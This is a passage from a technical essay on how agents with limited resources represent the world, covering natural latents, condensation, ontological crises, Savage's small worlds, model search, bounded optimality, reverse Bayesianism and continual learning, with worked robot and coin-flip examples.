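- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone determines $\Lambda$, and so does $X_2$ alone. In symbols, $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$, where $H(\Lambda\mid X)$ is the average number of bits still needed to specify $\Lambda$ after seeing $X$.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The coin is flipped 1,000 times, with $X_1$ the first 500 flips and $X_2$ the rest. The first half helps predict the second when $\theta$ is unknown, since 400 heads in the first suggest about 400 in the second. Once $\theta$ is known, the first half gives no further information about the second, so $\theta$ satisfies mediation. Either half also gives an estimate of $\theta$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/500}$, which is at most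 about 0.022.

No finite number of flips determines the bias exactly, so redundancy holds only approximately. Suppose $\Lambda$ records only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias. One half of the flips then leaves about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$ on average. But the rounding weakens mediation, because the halves still share about 0.6 bits of information about where in that tenth the bias lies, compared with about 3.4 bits in total. Longer runs allow finer rounding, which makes these errors smaller as a fraction of the shared information, but not smaller in bits.

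### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

1. If Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, she can calculate it from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone. For any given value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the results of her two calculations are independent too. But they are always equal. Independent quantities that are always equal can't vary, so the value of Bob's latent fixes the value of Alice's.
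2. Conversely, Bob may use $X_1$ itself as his latent. It satisfies mediation trivially, because given $X_1$ there is nothing left in $X_1$ to depend on $X_2$. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, her latent must be a function of $X_1$. Bob may also use $X_2$, so it must be a function of $X_2$ as well, and that is redundancy.

If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. In the approximate version,

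$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}}\mid\Lambda_{\text{Bob}})\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share given Bob's latent, and $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the most uncertainty that either observation leaves about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for two batches of 1,000 flips. Suppose Alice records whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch, and Bob's latent is the exact bias. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's record, so the bias leaves at most about 0.12. A direct calculation gives about 0.04.

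Temperature is a similar case. In a gas at equilibrium, any region of moderate size gives almost the same temperature, and the chaotic motion of the particles makes well-separated regions nearly independent given that temperature. An agent that explains everything these regions have in common must therefore have a latent that nearly determines the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also expect agents with limited bandwidth to converge on natural latents, because a natural latent carries the least information of any latent that satisfies mediation. They present this as an intuition and don't prove it.

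The theorem ignores computing time. Suppose each observation shows the same two large primes, and Alice remembers both primes while Bob remembers only their product. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, because a number has only one factorization into primes, but calculating the primes from the product may be infeasible.

### Where the conditions fail

A fact recorded in only one place can't be part of a natural latent. The result of the seventh flip appears in the first half of the flips and can't be recovered from the second. Alice could remember it along with the bias, and her latent would still satisfy mediation. But Bob can explain everything the halves have in common without it, so his latent may not contain it. Such facts can matter a great deal, for example when a note on the post-room door gives the location of the only spare key.

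Sometimes no useful natural latent exists. The earlier lamp correctly indicates a lock's state 90% of the time and shares 0.53 bits of information with it, but neither determines anything about the other for certain. A latent that copies the lamp satisfies mediation exactly but misses redundancy by 0.47 bits. A constant latent satisfies redundancy exactly, since there is nothing to determine, but misses mediation by 0.53 bits. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and the two observations are independent given that shared value.

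How the agents divide up their observations also matters. If each of the two parts is a single flip, they contain far too little information about the coin for its bias to satisfy redundancy, even roughly. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on a division and make the same predictions about it.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation concerns latent variables that let an agent answer questions efficiently. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook that has any of their tags. The less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the more efficient the system is. Information that bears on two questions belongs in a single notebook with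 both tags, so that the clerk doesn't fetch it twice. Ordinary compression would make the whole collection shorter, but the clerk might have to unpack all of it to answer one question. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) uses the term "local relevance" to mean that small parts of the information are enough to answer typical questions.

*Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two options in that topic. The topic carries one bit, and each word adds one more. The table shows how many bits are fetched for each set of questions.

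| How the agent stores the words | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in full | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Word 1 in full, and a topic shared by words 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| A topic shared by all three | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No method can fetch fewer bits than the answers contain. The method in the last row reaches this minimum for every set of questions, and Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. An agent that has one doesn't need to predict which questions will come up.

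Perfect condensations of the same data must also match. *A summary of condensation* (2026) reports Eisenstat's theorem that, for any group of variables, the set of all latents that bear on every member of the group in one perfect condensation is a function of the corresponding set in the other, and vice versa. It also shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case. When the condensations are imperfect, some information may end up in neighbouring latents, so recovering one agent's concept can take a slightly larger set of the other agent's latents.

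A perfect condensation requires each latent to be recoverable from any one variable it bears on, a condition similar to redundancy. Many sets of variables have no perfect condensation. One example is the door that is locked exactly when two independent lights differ. Any two of the three variables contain two bits, and so do all three together. If a question about one variable requires reading one bit and a question about a pair requires two, no notebook can serve more than one variable, so a question about all three requires reading three bits, one more than they contain. Demski adds that the theory counts the information an agent fetches but ignores the computation needed to use it, a serious gap for a bounded agent. *Elementary condensation* notes that Eisenstat's paper provides no algorithm for finding good latents. It reports sensible results from trying the scoring method on small language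 models, but does not test whether two good condensations agree in practice.

### When a goal's objects disappear

An agent that replaces its model also has to restate its goals in terms of the new one. It faces an ontological crisis when the new model, though better, lacks the things it values. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and whose model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms. De Blanc rejects defining goals in terms of the agent's observations, as AIXI does with its rewards, even though this would avoid the problem. Designers care about the world, and observations are only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

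His own proposal translates the goal between models with a finite number of hidden states. It looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns each new state $s$ a probability distribution over old states $t$. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_t\phi(t\mid s)\,U_0(t)$$

A second map goes from old states to new ones. With good maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent should be able to translate the new model's state into the old model, predict the result there and translate it back. The models should also predict the same observations for a state and its translation. The method picks the maps that minimize the total KL divergence between direct and translated predictions, in both directions. This resembles the test for a causal abstraction, but allows some error.

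In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. A search for a way to match the new places to the old ones, run from ten random starting points, found several solutions. The best one matched each end to the same end of the old corridor. It matched the new second and fourth places to the old second and third, and split the middle place about evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which is the result we would want.

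The result is more doubtful if the agent's goal had been to stand in the third of the four places. The same map would then give a utility of 1 to the new fourth place and about 0.5 to the new third. Whoever set the goal may have meant "next to the right-hand end" or "two steps from the left," and the structure of the models can't show which.

The method also always produces a translation, because every new state has to map to some mixture of old ones. Suppose the robot's goal is to avoid disturbing the night watchman, and it discovers that the "watchman" is a timer that switches the lights on and off. If the timer's states behave like the watchman's, the robot will keep trying not to disturb the timer, though a person would probably drop the goal.

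de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it takes too much computation for large models. It assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths.

Some goals may not need this kind of translation. MIRI observes that everything people value exists only in high-level models, so their values can survive even a radical change in physics. Natural latents explain why in some cases. If the old model correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new model explains everything those parts have in common, the new model's latents must determine any natural latent of the old one. Temperature approximately meets these conditions, so an agent with de Blanc's original goal could in principle recover it from quantum physics. This guarantee doesn't cover goals that depend on a fact recorded in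 only one place.

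## Choosing a small model for the problem at hand

An agent that keeps several models of the same thing has to pick one before it can calculate anything. Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of Bayesian decision theory, ran into this problem when he asked what an agent would need to know to follow his theory. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) describes decisions in terms of acts, their consequences and states of the world. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that a state is a description detailed enough to work out the consequences of every act. With states that detailed, an agent would have to choose one plan for its whole life, covering everything that might happen.

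Savage called this idea "utterly ridiculous" and thought that people could not even plan a picnic that way. He proposed considering only a small world, a simplified version of the fully detailed grand world. The delivery robot's small world for its trip to the post room might have just two states, fire door open and fire door shut, and one kind of consequence, the number of minutes the trip takes.

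### When a small world gives the right answer

Suppose the door is open on 60% of mornings. As before, the trip takes two minutes if the door is open, eight if the robot tries it and finds it shut, and five by the long way round. Trying the door takes 4.4 minutes on average, so the robot tries it. But on a third of the mornings when the door is open, trolleys behind it lengthen the trip to six minutes. The true average is then 5.2 minutes, so the robot should go the long way.

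The robot can correct this mistake without adding trolleys to its model. It only has to replace the two minutes with three and a third, the average for all mornings when the door is open. Savage expected small worlds to work like this, with acts whose results are really uncertain standing in for sure consequences. On this view, a small world is certain to agree with the grand world if, for every act $a$ and small-world state $\bar s$,

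$$\bar P(\bar s)=\sum_{s\in\bar s}P(s),\qquad \bar U(a,\bar s)=\sum_{s\in\bar s}P(s\mid\bar s)\,U(a,s)$$

where $s$ runs over the detailed states that $\bar s$ merges, and $U$ is the value of an act's result. Every act then has the same expected value in both worlds. The choice can also come out right when the numbers are somewhat wrong. If the trolleys stretched the trip to only three minutes, trying the door would take 4.6 minutes on average and would still be the better option.

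The right-hand sides of these equations refer to the grand world, so an agent that could check them would not need the small one. The error bounds for coarse models don't solve this problem, because they require a limit on how wrong the coarse model is. Experience helps with repeated tasks. A robot that times its trips will come to estimate them at three and a third minutes without noticing the trolleys. It has no such record for a decision it makes only once, or for effects that show up years later.

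### Building the small world first

Savage admitted that he had no general criteria for choosing small worlds and left the choice to judgement and experience. Later decision theorists disagree about how much of his theory applies outside small worlds.

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that Savage's axioms require only that an agent's decisions be consistent with each other. People become consistent by making snap judgements, working out what these imply and revising any that clash. Savage revised his own answers to a puzzle about gambles when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that they broke his axioms. But nobody can finish this process without considering every piece of information that might arrive. Binmore thinks an agent should reconsider its judgements when something happens whose implications it never worked out, even if this reverses its view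 of which of two events is more likely. He thinks economists are wrong to apply Bayes' rule everywhere, and compares this to using flat-earth geometry on a globe.

*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) accepts that adding detail to a small world can change the agent's choice, and recommends enlarging the model over time. It rejects the ideal that a small world's numbers already reflect everything it leaves out. Enlarging the model exposes the agent to a hypothetical Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, because the agent might favour one bet before thinking further and an incompatible one afterwards. The danger is slight, since an agent that has committed to the first bet can decline the second.

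Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, divides decision-making into two stages, in which the agent first builds a small world and then uses probability and expected utility inside it. Greco motivates the first stage with Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its successor tries to work out every side effect of pulling the wagon, and is still doing so when the bomb goes off. A third robot runs out of time while listing the implications it has judged irrelevant. None of these robots uses probabilities, so an agent that abandoned probability would still have to decide what to consider.

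The two-stage view conflicts with regularity, the principle that an agent should give every coherent hypothesis some probability. For example, a poker player's small world contains only the 52 standard cards, so the player gives no probability to an opponent holding an "earl of quills". Ignoring some possibilities may even be the best use of memory, as it can be for an agent in *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) that has too many states for its memory.

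One could add a catch-all state, "something else", with a probability of 1%. But the player would then need to know what calling a bet is worth in that state. The other states would still leave out possibilities, since a player with the better hand might call the bet, win and get shot by a furious opponent. Greco would rather have the agent replace its small world when it meets something the model didn't allow for. He concedes that the first stage is still a black box, so his view shows where the difficulty is but doesn't resolve it.

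### Searching over small models

Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, describes one way to carry out the first stage. The agent has a finite list of models and would like to forecast with their belief-weighted average, called a mixture. It can't compute the mixture because it can run only two models at a time. Laskey has it search the list as follows:

1. Forecast the next event with the current model.
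2. Pick an alternative at random, in a way that gives every model on the list some chance.
3. After the event, multiply each of the two models' prior probability by the probability that the model gives to all the data so far.
4. Keep the model with the larger product.

Suppose the robot's list contains nine rates for the fire door, from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, with equal priors, and the door has been open on eight of ten mornings. If the robot's current model is 50% and the search picks 90%, the robot will switch, because 90% makes the record about 4.4 times as likely. It will switch again when the search picks 80%, and no other model on the list can replace that one until more data arrive. The robot now forecasts an 80% chance that the door will be open, while the full mixture would forecast about 75%.

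Laskey proved that if one of the models is true and the search visits every model infinitely often, the agent's forecasts converge to those of the true model. The posterior probabilities eventually settle, and once the search finds a model with the highest probability after that, no less probable model can replace it. An agent that believes its mixture of models can therefore expect its forecasts to become almost identical to the mixture's.

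The condition is weak because the chance of visiting the true model can be tiny and can even shrink over time, as long as the visits never stop. For the same reason, the theorem gives no estimate of how long the search will take. Laskey points out that real forecasters can't wait forever and need good diagnostics to help them choose which model to try next.

The comparison in step 3 also requires the agent to remember all its data. (A group of advisers could avoid this if each kept a running score for one model and reported it when asked.) In a version with forgetting, the agent compares the two models only on data from a trial period, and its forecasts no longer converge. Suppose the door's true rate is 80% and the alternative is 60%. In a trial of ten mornings, the false model fits better if the door is open seven times or fewer, which has a probability of 32%. With 100 mornings the probability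 falls to about 1%, but a robot that starts with a bad model is stuck with it for at least 100 mornings. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them, and expects, but does not prove, that a suitable schedule would restore convergence.

If every model on the list is false, the search without forgetting settles on the one with the best average log score, so it has the same weaknesses as ordinary Bayesian learning with false hypotheses.

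### What a finer model is worth

The search tries a new model at every step, whatever is at stake. An agent could instead estimate what a better model would be worth to it. Suppose the robot has time for one of two jobs. Job A is worth 5 points. Job B is worth 0 or 8 with equal chance, and a finer model of the building would reveal which. Without the finer model, B is worth 4 on average, so the robot picks A and gets 5. With it, the robot picks B when B is worth 8 and A otherwise, for an average of

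$$\tfrac12\cdot 8+\tfrac12\cdot 5=6.5$$

Refining the model raises the expected value by 1.5, so it pays only if it costs less than 1.5. In general, the net value of a computation with possible results $r$ and cost $c$ is

$$\mathbb E_r\Big[\max_a\mathbb E[U(a)\mid r]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb E[U(a)]-c$$

If B were worth 0 or 4, the robot would pick A either way, so the finer model would add nothing, however accurate it was. If B is worth 0 or 8 but the finer model is right only 80% of the time, the average falls to 5.7 and the gain to 0.7. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten multiplies the gain by ten, but the finer model still takes the same amount of computing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that computer systems often use a decision of this kind to set their level of precision, putting more effort into choices where a lot is at stake.

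Psychologists apply the same idea to people and call it resource-rational analysis. Its central assumption, as Davis describes it in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, is that people think until a more accurate answer is no longer worth the extra effort. This can explain anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. Some methods of approximating a Bayesian answer start from an initial guess and improve it step by step. If each step takes a lot of effort, it makes sense to stop while the estimate is still too near the starting point.

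Davis objects that researchers usually fix how the agent represents a problem and then look only for the best way to calculate with that representation. Even an approximate Bayesian answer can take too long to compute, and a simple heuristic sometimes does better with the same resources. An agent should therefore choose its representation of the problem (its small world) and its method of calculation together.

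The label "resource-rational" can also easily become empty. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, accepts that if anything that impairs performance counts as a constraint, every agent does its best within its constraints and no evidence could show otherwise. He asks instead which constraints an agent has, and recommends assuming as few as possible at first, because behaviour can refute the claim that people have no memory limit but never the claim that they have one.

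### The cost of deciding whether to think

The calculation for the two jobs used known odds and payoffs, but the robot would really have to estimate them, which takes time. Deciding whether the estimate is worthwhile also takes time, as does deciding whether to make that decision, and so on without end. Stopping at the second level doesn't help much, because choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original decision.

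Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by ranking whole programs instead of individual decisions or computations. For a machine $M$ and a range of environments $\mathbf E$, a bounded-optimal agent runs

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E)$$

where $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs that the machine can run and $V$ is the average utility it achieves with each. The world moves on while the machine computes, so $V$ already includes the cost of every kind of thinking. A chess program that finds perfect moves but runs out of time on its clock gets a low score.

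Suppose a finer model costs the robot 1 point. On half of its trips job B is worth 0 or 8, and on the other half it is worth 0 or 4. Three programs then compare as follows:

| Program | Average result |
|---|---|
| Never refine the model | 5.00 |
| Always refine it | 4.75 |
| Check the kind of job for 0.1 points, and refine only if B might be worth 8 | 5.15 |

The program that checks is the best of the three. If the penalty for checking were 0.3 points, that program's average would fall to 4.95 and the robot would do better never to refine. The robot doesn't have to decide whether checking is worthwhile in either case, because the ranking already includes the penalty.

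Russell and Subramanian applied the idea to a model of a machine that has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives, without knowing when that will be. The best program ran several reading routines in turn, starting with quick ones, so that it had some answer ready if the next letter came early. At the most productive speed, about six letters a minute, this program did about 7% better than the best single routine on the same machine.

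They also showed how an agent can handle a deadline it doesn't know. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best programs for two, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose the real deadline comes after $t$ seconds. The first program designed for at least $t$ seconds needs less than $2t$ seconds, and all the programs up to and including it take less than $4t$ seconds in total. On a machine four times as fast, the agent therefore does at least as well as one that knew the deadline.

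Someone still has to find the best program, and even a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ possible programs. The reply moves the regress from the agent to its designer, or to a process of learning or evolution. This is progress when the same program will make thousands of decisions, because the work of finding it is spread over all of them. But $V$ depends on which environments the agent will meet, so an agent cannot verify that it is bounded-optimal, just as it cannot check a small world against the grand one. However, Russell and Subramanian show that, for simple programs in repeated, independent tasks, small errors in learning the routines and estimating their quality lead to only a small loss.

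### Discovering a possibility the model left out

Laskey's search and the value of computation both assume that the agent can already describe the possibilities it might need. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) uses two imaginary helpers to show the limits of this assumption. A clairvoyant can answer any question about variables the agent has defined, such as how a coin will land. If an opponent is going to have a heart attack while the coin is in the air, the agent could learn this only by asking a psychic whether anything strange was going to happen.

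Bayes' rule can't tell an agent what to believe when it discovers a possibility it had not represented, because it has no earlier probability to update. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case called reverse Bayesianism. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as

$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)}=\frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)}$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, and $E$ and $F$ are any two events it could already describe. The new possibility takes its probability from the old ones in proportion, so their ratios stay the same. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

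This is reasonable when the discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities. Suppose the robot expects the next item of post to be a letter with probability 0.6 and a box with probability 0.4. It then finds a cardboard tube, a kind of item it had never considered, and assigns probability 0.1 to the next item being a tube. The probability of a letter falls to 0.54 and that of a box to 0.36, so their ratio is still three to two. The existence of tubes is no reason to think that letters are more or less common relative to boxes than the robot had assumed. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies reverse Bayesianism to this kind of sampling, in which an agent may draw an object unlike any it has seen.

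Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue against the rule as a general requirement, because a new possibility can change how well the evidence supports the old ones. Suppose the robot thinks the caretaker is equally likely to be on or off duty tonight. It believes that the fire door is open on 90% of nights when he is on duty and 10% when he is off. It finds the door open, so it gives odds of nine to one that he is on duty. Then it learns that the building has a ventilation system, which it had never considered, that opens the door on 80% of nights whether or not he is on duty.

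Reverse Bayesianism would keep the odds that the caretaker is on duty at nine to one. But if the ventilation system works independently of everything else, the door is open on 98% of nights when he is on duty and 82% of nights when he is off. The open door is then only weak evidence that he is on duty, and the odds should fall to about 1.2 to one. The robot can keep the even odds it gave before it saw the door, but it must give up the nine-to-one ratio it held, even before looking, between "on duty with the door open" and "off duty with the door open".

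The agent therefore has to work out which of its old ratios depended on the missing possibility, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't show it how. The rule also works only if the old events still make sense after the discovery, which they may not in an ontological crisis. Even when they do, the robot has to go back to its original odds and reconsider what it saw given the new possibility. It can't do this if it has kept only the final odds of nine to one.

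## Why an agent with limited memory keeps relearning

An agent that has kept only its conclusions can't reinterpret the evidence behind them, but it can often gather new evidence and learn again. Relearning may be a better use of a small agent's memory than trying to keep everything it has learned, even if the laws of its environment never change.

### A fixed building that seems to change

Suppose the robot checks the same doors repeatedly. It passes 500 doors in the north wing, each open with probability 0.9, then 500 in the south wing, each open with probability 0.1, and then starts again. The robot can't tell the wings apart and can store only one number, its estimate of the probability that the next door is open. The best fixed estimate is 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25 per door. If the robot instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation,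 the error falls to about 0.10, even though it has to relearn the rate every time it changes wings. A robot that could store both rates and keep track of which wing it was in would have an error of 0.09.

Following the best current solution in this way, rather than converging on a single one, is called tracking. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, showed that tracking can do better than any converging algorithm even when the problem never changes. They demonstrated this on a small artificial problem and with a program that learns to play Go.

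Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis implies that many agents are in the robot's position. According to the Canadian research institute Amii's (2023) summary of a talk by Javed, the hypothesis is that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent can't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. This is a stronger claim than saying that an agent has no room for an exact model of its world, because a good policy can be much smaller than a model. Javed concludes that algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning are promising for such problems.

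Even in a big world, tracking is worthwhile only if the recent past is a better guide to the near future than the distant past is. If the robot visited doors from the two wings in random order, its moving estimate would have an error of 0.26, slightly higher than if it always predicted 0.5. If it alternates between wings, tracking does better than that fixed prediction only when each stay lasts longer than about 13 doors.

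### Speed and noise

A running average and a tracking estimate follow the same rule with different step sizes:

$$m_t=m_{t-1}+\alpha_t\,(x_t-m_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is the estimate after observation $x_t$. Setting the step size $\alpha_t$ to $1/t$ makes $m_t$ the average of all observations so far. A constant step size gives more weight to recent observations.

Suppose the observations are noisy, with a mean of 0 for the first 1,000 steps and a mean of 1 after that. After 100 more steps, the running average is about 100/1,100, or 0.09. An estimate with a constant step size of 0.1 is already close to 1, because only $0.9^{100}$ of the gap remains. The running average takes another 900 steps to reach 0.5.

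The price of this speed is noise that never goes away. With a constant step size $\alpha$, an observation made $k$ steps ago has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. If the noise is independent from step to step, the variance of the estimate settles at the sum of the squared weights, times the variance $\sigma^2$ of one observation:

$$\sigma^2\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{2k}=\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\sigma^2$$

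For $\alpha=0.1$, this variance stays at about $0.053\,\sigma^2$ however long the agent runs, the same as for a plain average of 19 observations. The running average had a variance of only $0.001\,\sigma^2$ just before the change. A step size of 0.01 would cut the permanent noise to $0.005\,\sigma^2$, but 100 steps after the change the estimate would have reached only 0.63.

The right step size depends on how often things change, which the agent may also have to learn. Sutton and colleagues used a second algorithm to adjust the step size from experience. This had a large long-term effect on performance in their artificial problem, but only a small one in a similar problem where the learner could converge.

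The agent can also cause the changes it has to track. *Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* points out that when an agent improves its policy while estimating that policy's value, the value keeps changing, even in a stationary environment.

### Limiting what the agent can remember

In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) note that an agent with a fixed amount of memory can't even keep an exact running average forever. After a million coin flips, the number of heads has a million and one possible values, so it takes 20 bits to store, and this requirement keeps growing with more flips. The agent must eventually round its estimate, ignore some data or forget.

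One proposal is to judge agents by their average reward over an unlimited future, with a limit on how much they can compute per step. By this standard, forgetting does no harm if the information will never matter again, and little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly. For example, someone who forgets how to fill in a tax form loses little if they can quickly work it out again each year. A drawback of this standard is that an agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps can get the same score as one that doesn't.

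One example is a program that predicts electricity prices in a market with two seasons, each with its own fixed pattern. A program large enough to store both patterns eventually learns them and stops changing, but a smaller one has to relearn each pattern when its season returns. The market is the same for both programs, so the need to relearn comes from the smaller program's size.

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, put the limit directly on memory. If $H_t$ is the agent's history and $U_t$ is what it has in memory, the agent's capacity $c$ is a cap on their mutual information, $I(H_t;U_t)\le c$. Its error is the average KL divergence between the forecasts it could make from its full history and the forecasts it makes from memory. They split this error into two parts:

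$$\text{error}=\text{average over } t \text{ of}\;\Big[\underbrace{I(F_t;U_{t-1}\mid U_t,X_t)}_{\text{forgetting}}+\underbrace{I(F_t;X_t\mid U_t)}_{\text{implasticity}}\Big]$$

where $X_t$ is the latest observation and $F_t$ stands for all later ones. Forgetting is useful information that the agent had and dropped. Implasticity is useful information that it saw and failed to store.

Suppose two doors each had even odds of being open, and the robot will later have to forecast both. Its memory holds one bit, which records that door 1 is open. When it sees door 2, it can either overwrite that record and lose a bit to forgetting, or keep the record and lose a bit to implasticity. If it were never going to pass door 1 again, it would lose nothing useful by overwriting the record.

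Kumar and colleagues call an environment non-stationary relative to an agent if new observations never stop providing information about the future that the agent's memory lacks. Even in such an environment, the agent may have no reason to keep learning. Suppose its memory is a list of 20 flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Each new flip provides more information about the bias, but to store it the agent has to delete another flip that is just as informative. It can therefore keep the first 20 flips forever and do as well as if it always kept the latest 20. Kumar and colleagues concede that an agent can stop learning without loss when every part of its history is equally informative about the future, but they argue that such environments don't reflect reality. They want researchers to test agents in simulated worlds where the best bounded agent never stops learning.

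They also want worlds in which extra capacity always helps substantially, with error shrinking in proportion to $1/c^k$ for some positive $k$. Their example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton in the same family as rules 15, 30 and 54. It can run any program if its row of cells is infinite. In their test the world had 32 cells, and networks that saw 16 of them predicted those cells up to 16 steps ahead. For the longer forecasts, doubling a network's capacity roughly halved its error. They restarted the world from a new state every 100 steps to keep it from repeating, so some of the novelty came from the restarts and not from the automaton.

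### An agent inside the Game of Life

A cap on information is hard to measure or enforce outside simple examples, and someone has to choose its size. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its environment.

Their environments are universal, meaning they can run any program, and local, meaning the same rule updates every cell using only a finite neighbourhood. Conway's Game of Life is both. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, in which a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell one step ahead therefore requires the current colours of a block of nine cells. Predicting it two steps ahead requires 25 cells, and ten steps ahead requires 441.

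The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite part of the grid. Some of its cells hold its inputs, some its outputs and the rest its internal state. One function computes the output from the input and internal state, and another computes the next internal state. With $n$ internal cells of two colours, the agent has at most $2^n$ internal states, so there are always patterns of behaviour it can't produce. Enlarging the agent doesn't remove the limit, because the grid is infinite.

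Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the outside world can affect an agent's internal cells only through its input cells, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that it sees only part of the state. The agent is then equivalent to a policy with memory. Under this condition, standard reinforcement learning still applies even though the agent is made of the same cells as its world. But the condition rules out much of what is distinctive about embedded agents. For example, a power surge that scrambles the robot's memory changes its internal state without passing through its sensors.

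### Interactivity

The limit on size doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues supply one with an objective called interactivity:

$$\mathbb I_T=K(b_{\text{future}})-K(b_{\text{future}}\mid b_{\text{past}})$$

Here $b_{\text{future}}$ is the record of the agent's inputs and outputs over the next $T$ steps and $b_{\text{past}}$ is the record so far. $K$ is a record's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, with or without access to the past record. Interactivity is high when the agent's behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. The table gives approximate values, in bits, for a robot's next 1,000 steps.

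| Behaviour | Complexity | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies new coin flips as it sees them | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Replays 1,000 flips that it saw earlier | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures the capability for continually adaptive behaviour, and call this a thesis because it is speculative and philosophical. The last row is a reason to doubt the thesis, because a robot that replays a recording gets a high score without revising anything it has learned.

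Their first theorem puts the highest interactivity an agent can reach between a fixed fraction of its capacity and roughly its full capacity. For the lower bound, they describe an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search possible futures for one that scores well. For the upper bound, they assume that a record of behaviour can't be much more complex than the agent that generated it. But the record includes inputs, which the environment may have generated. A robot with almost no memory, watching a million-bit recording for the second time, would seem to have an interactivity of about a million bits. The upper bound looks safer for agents that control everything they observe.

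No program can compute $K$ in general, so the second theorem uses a version of interactivity based on prediction errors. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. The agent's score is the total squared error the predictor would make if it were frozen now, minus the total it would make if it kept learning. For example, if the squared errors on the next three steps are 4, 5 and 6 for the frozen predictor and 4, 2 and 1 for the learning predictor, the score is 15 − 7 = 8.

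The theorem states that an agent maximizing this score is limited by its finite capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. If the predictor stops learning, the two totals are the same and the score is zero by definition. If the policy stops changing, its actions settle into a regular pattern that the predictor can learn completely, after which further learning gains nothing. For automata in general, the proof equates "stops learning" with never updating the internal state. Such a robot couldn't remember which door it tried last, so this part of the proof shows that agents need memory, which is a much weaker claim than that they need to relearn.

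### A test with no outside world

Lewandowski and colleagues tested this objective on an agent that observes only its own actions. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the policy is a neural network that turns the previous action into the next one. A linear predictor learns to forecast future actions. At each step, the policy changes to make the next ten actions hard to predict for a frozen copy of the predictor but easy for a copy that keeps learning.

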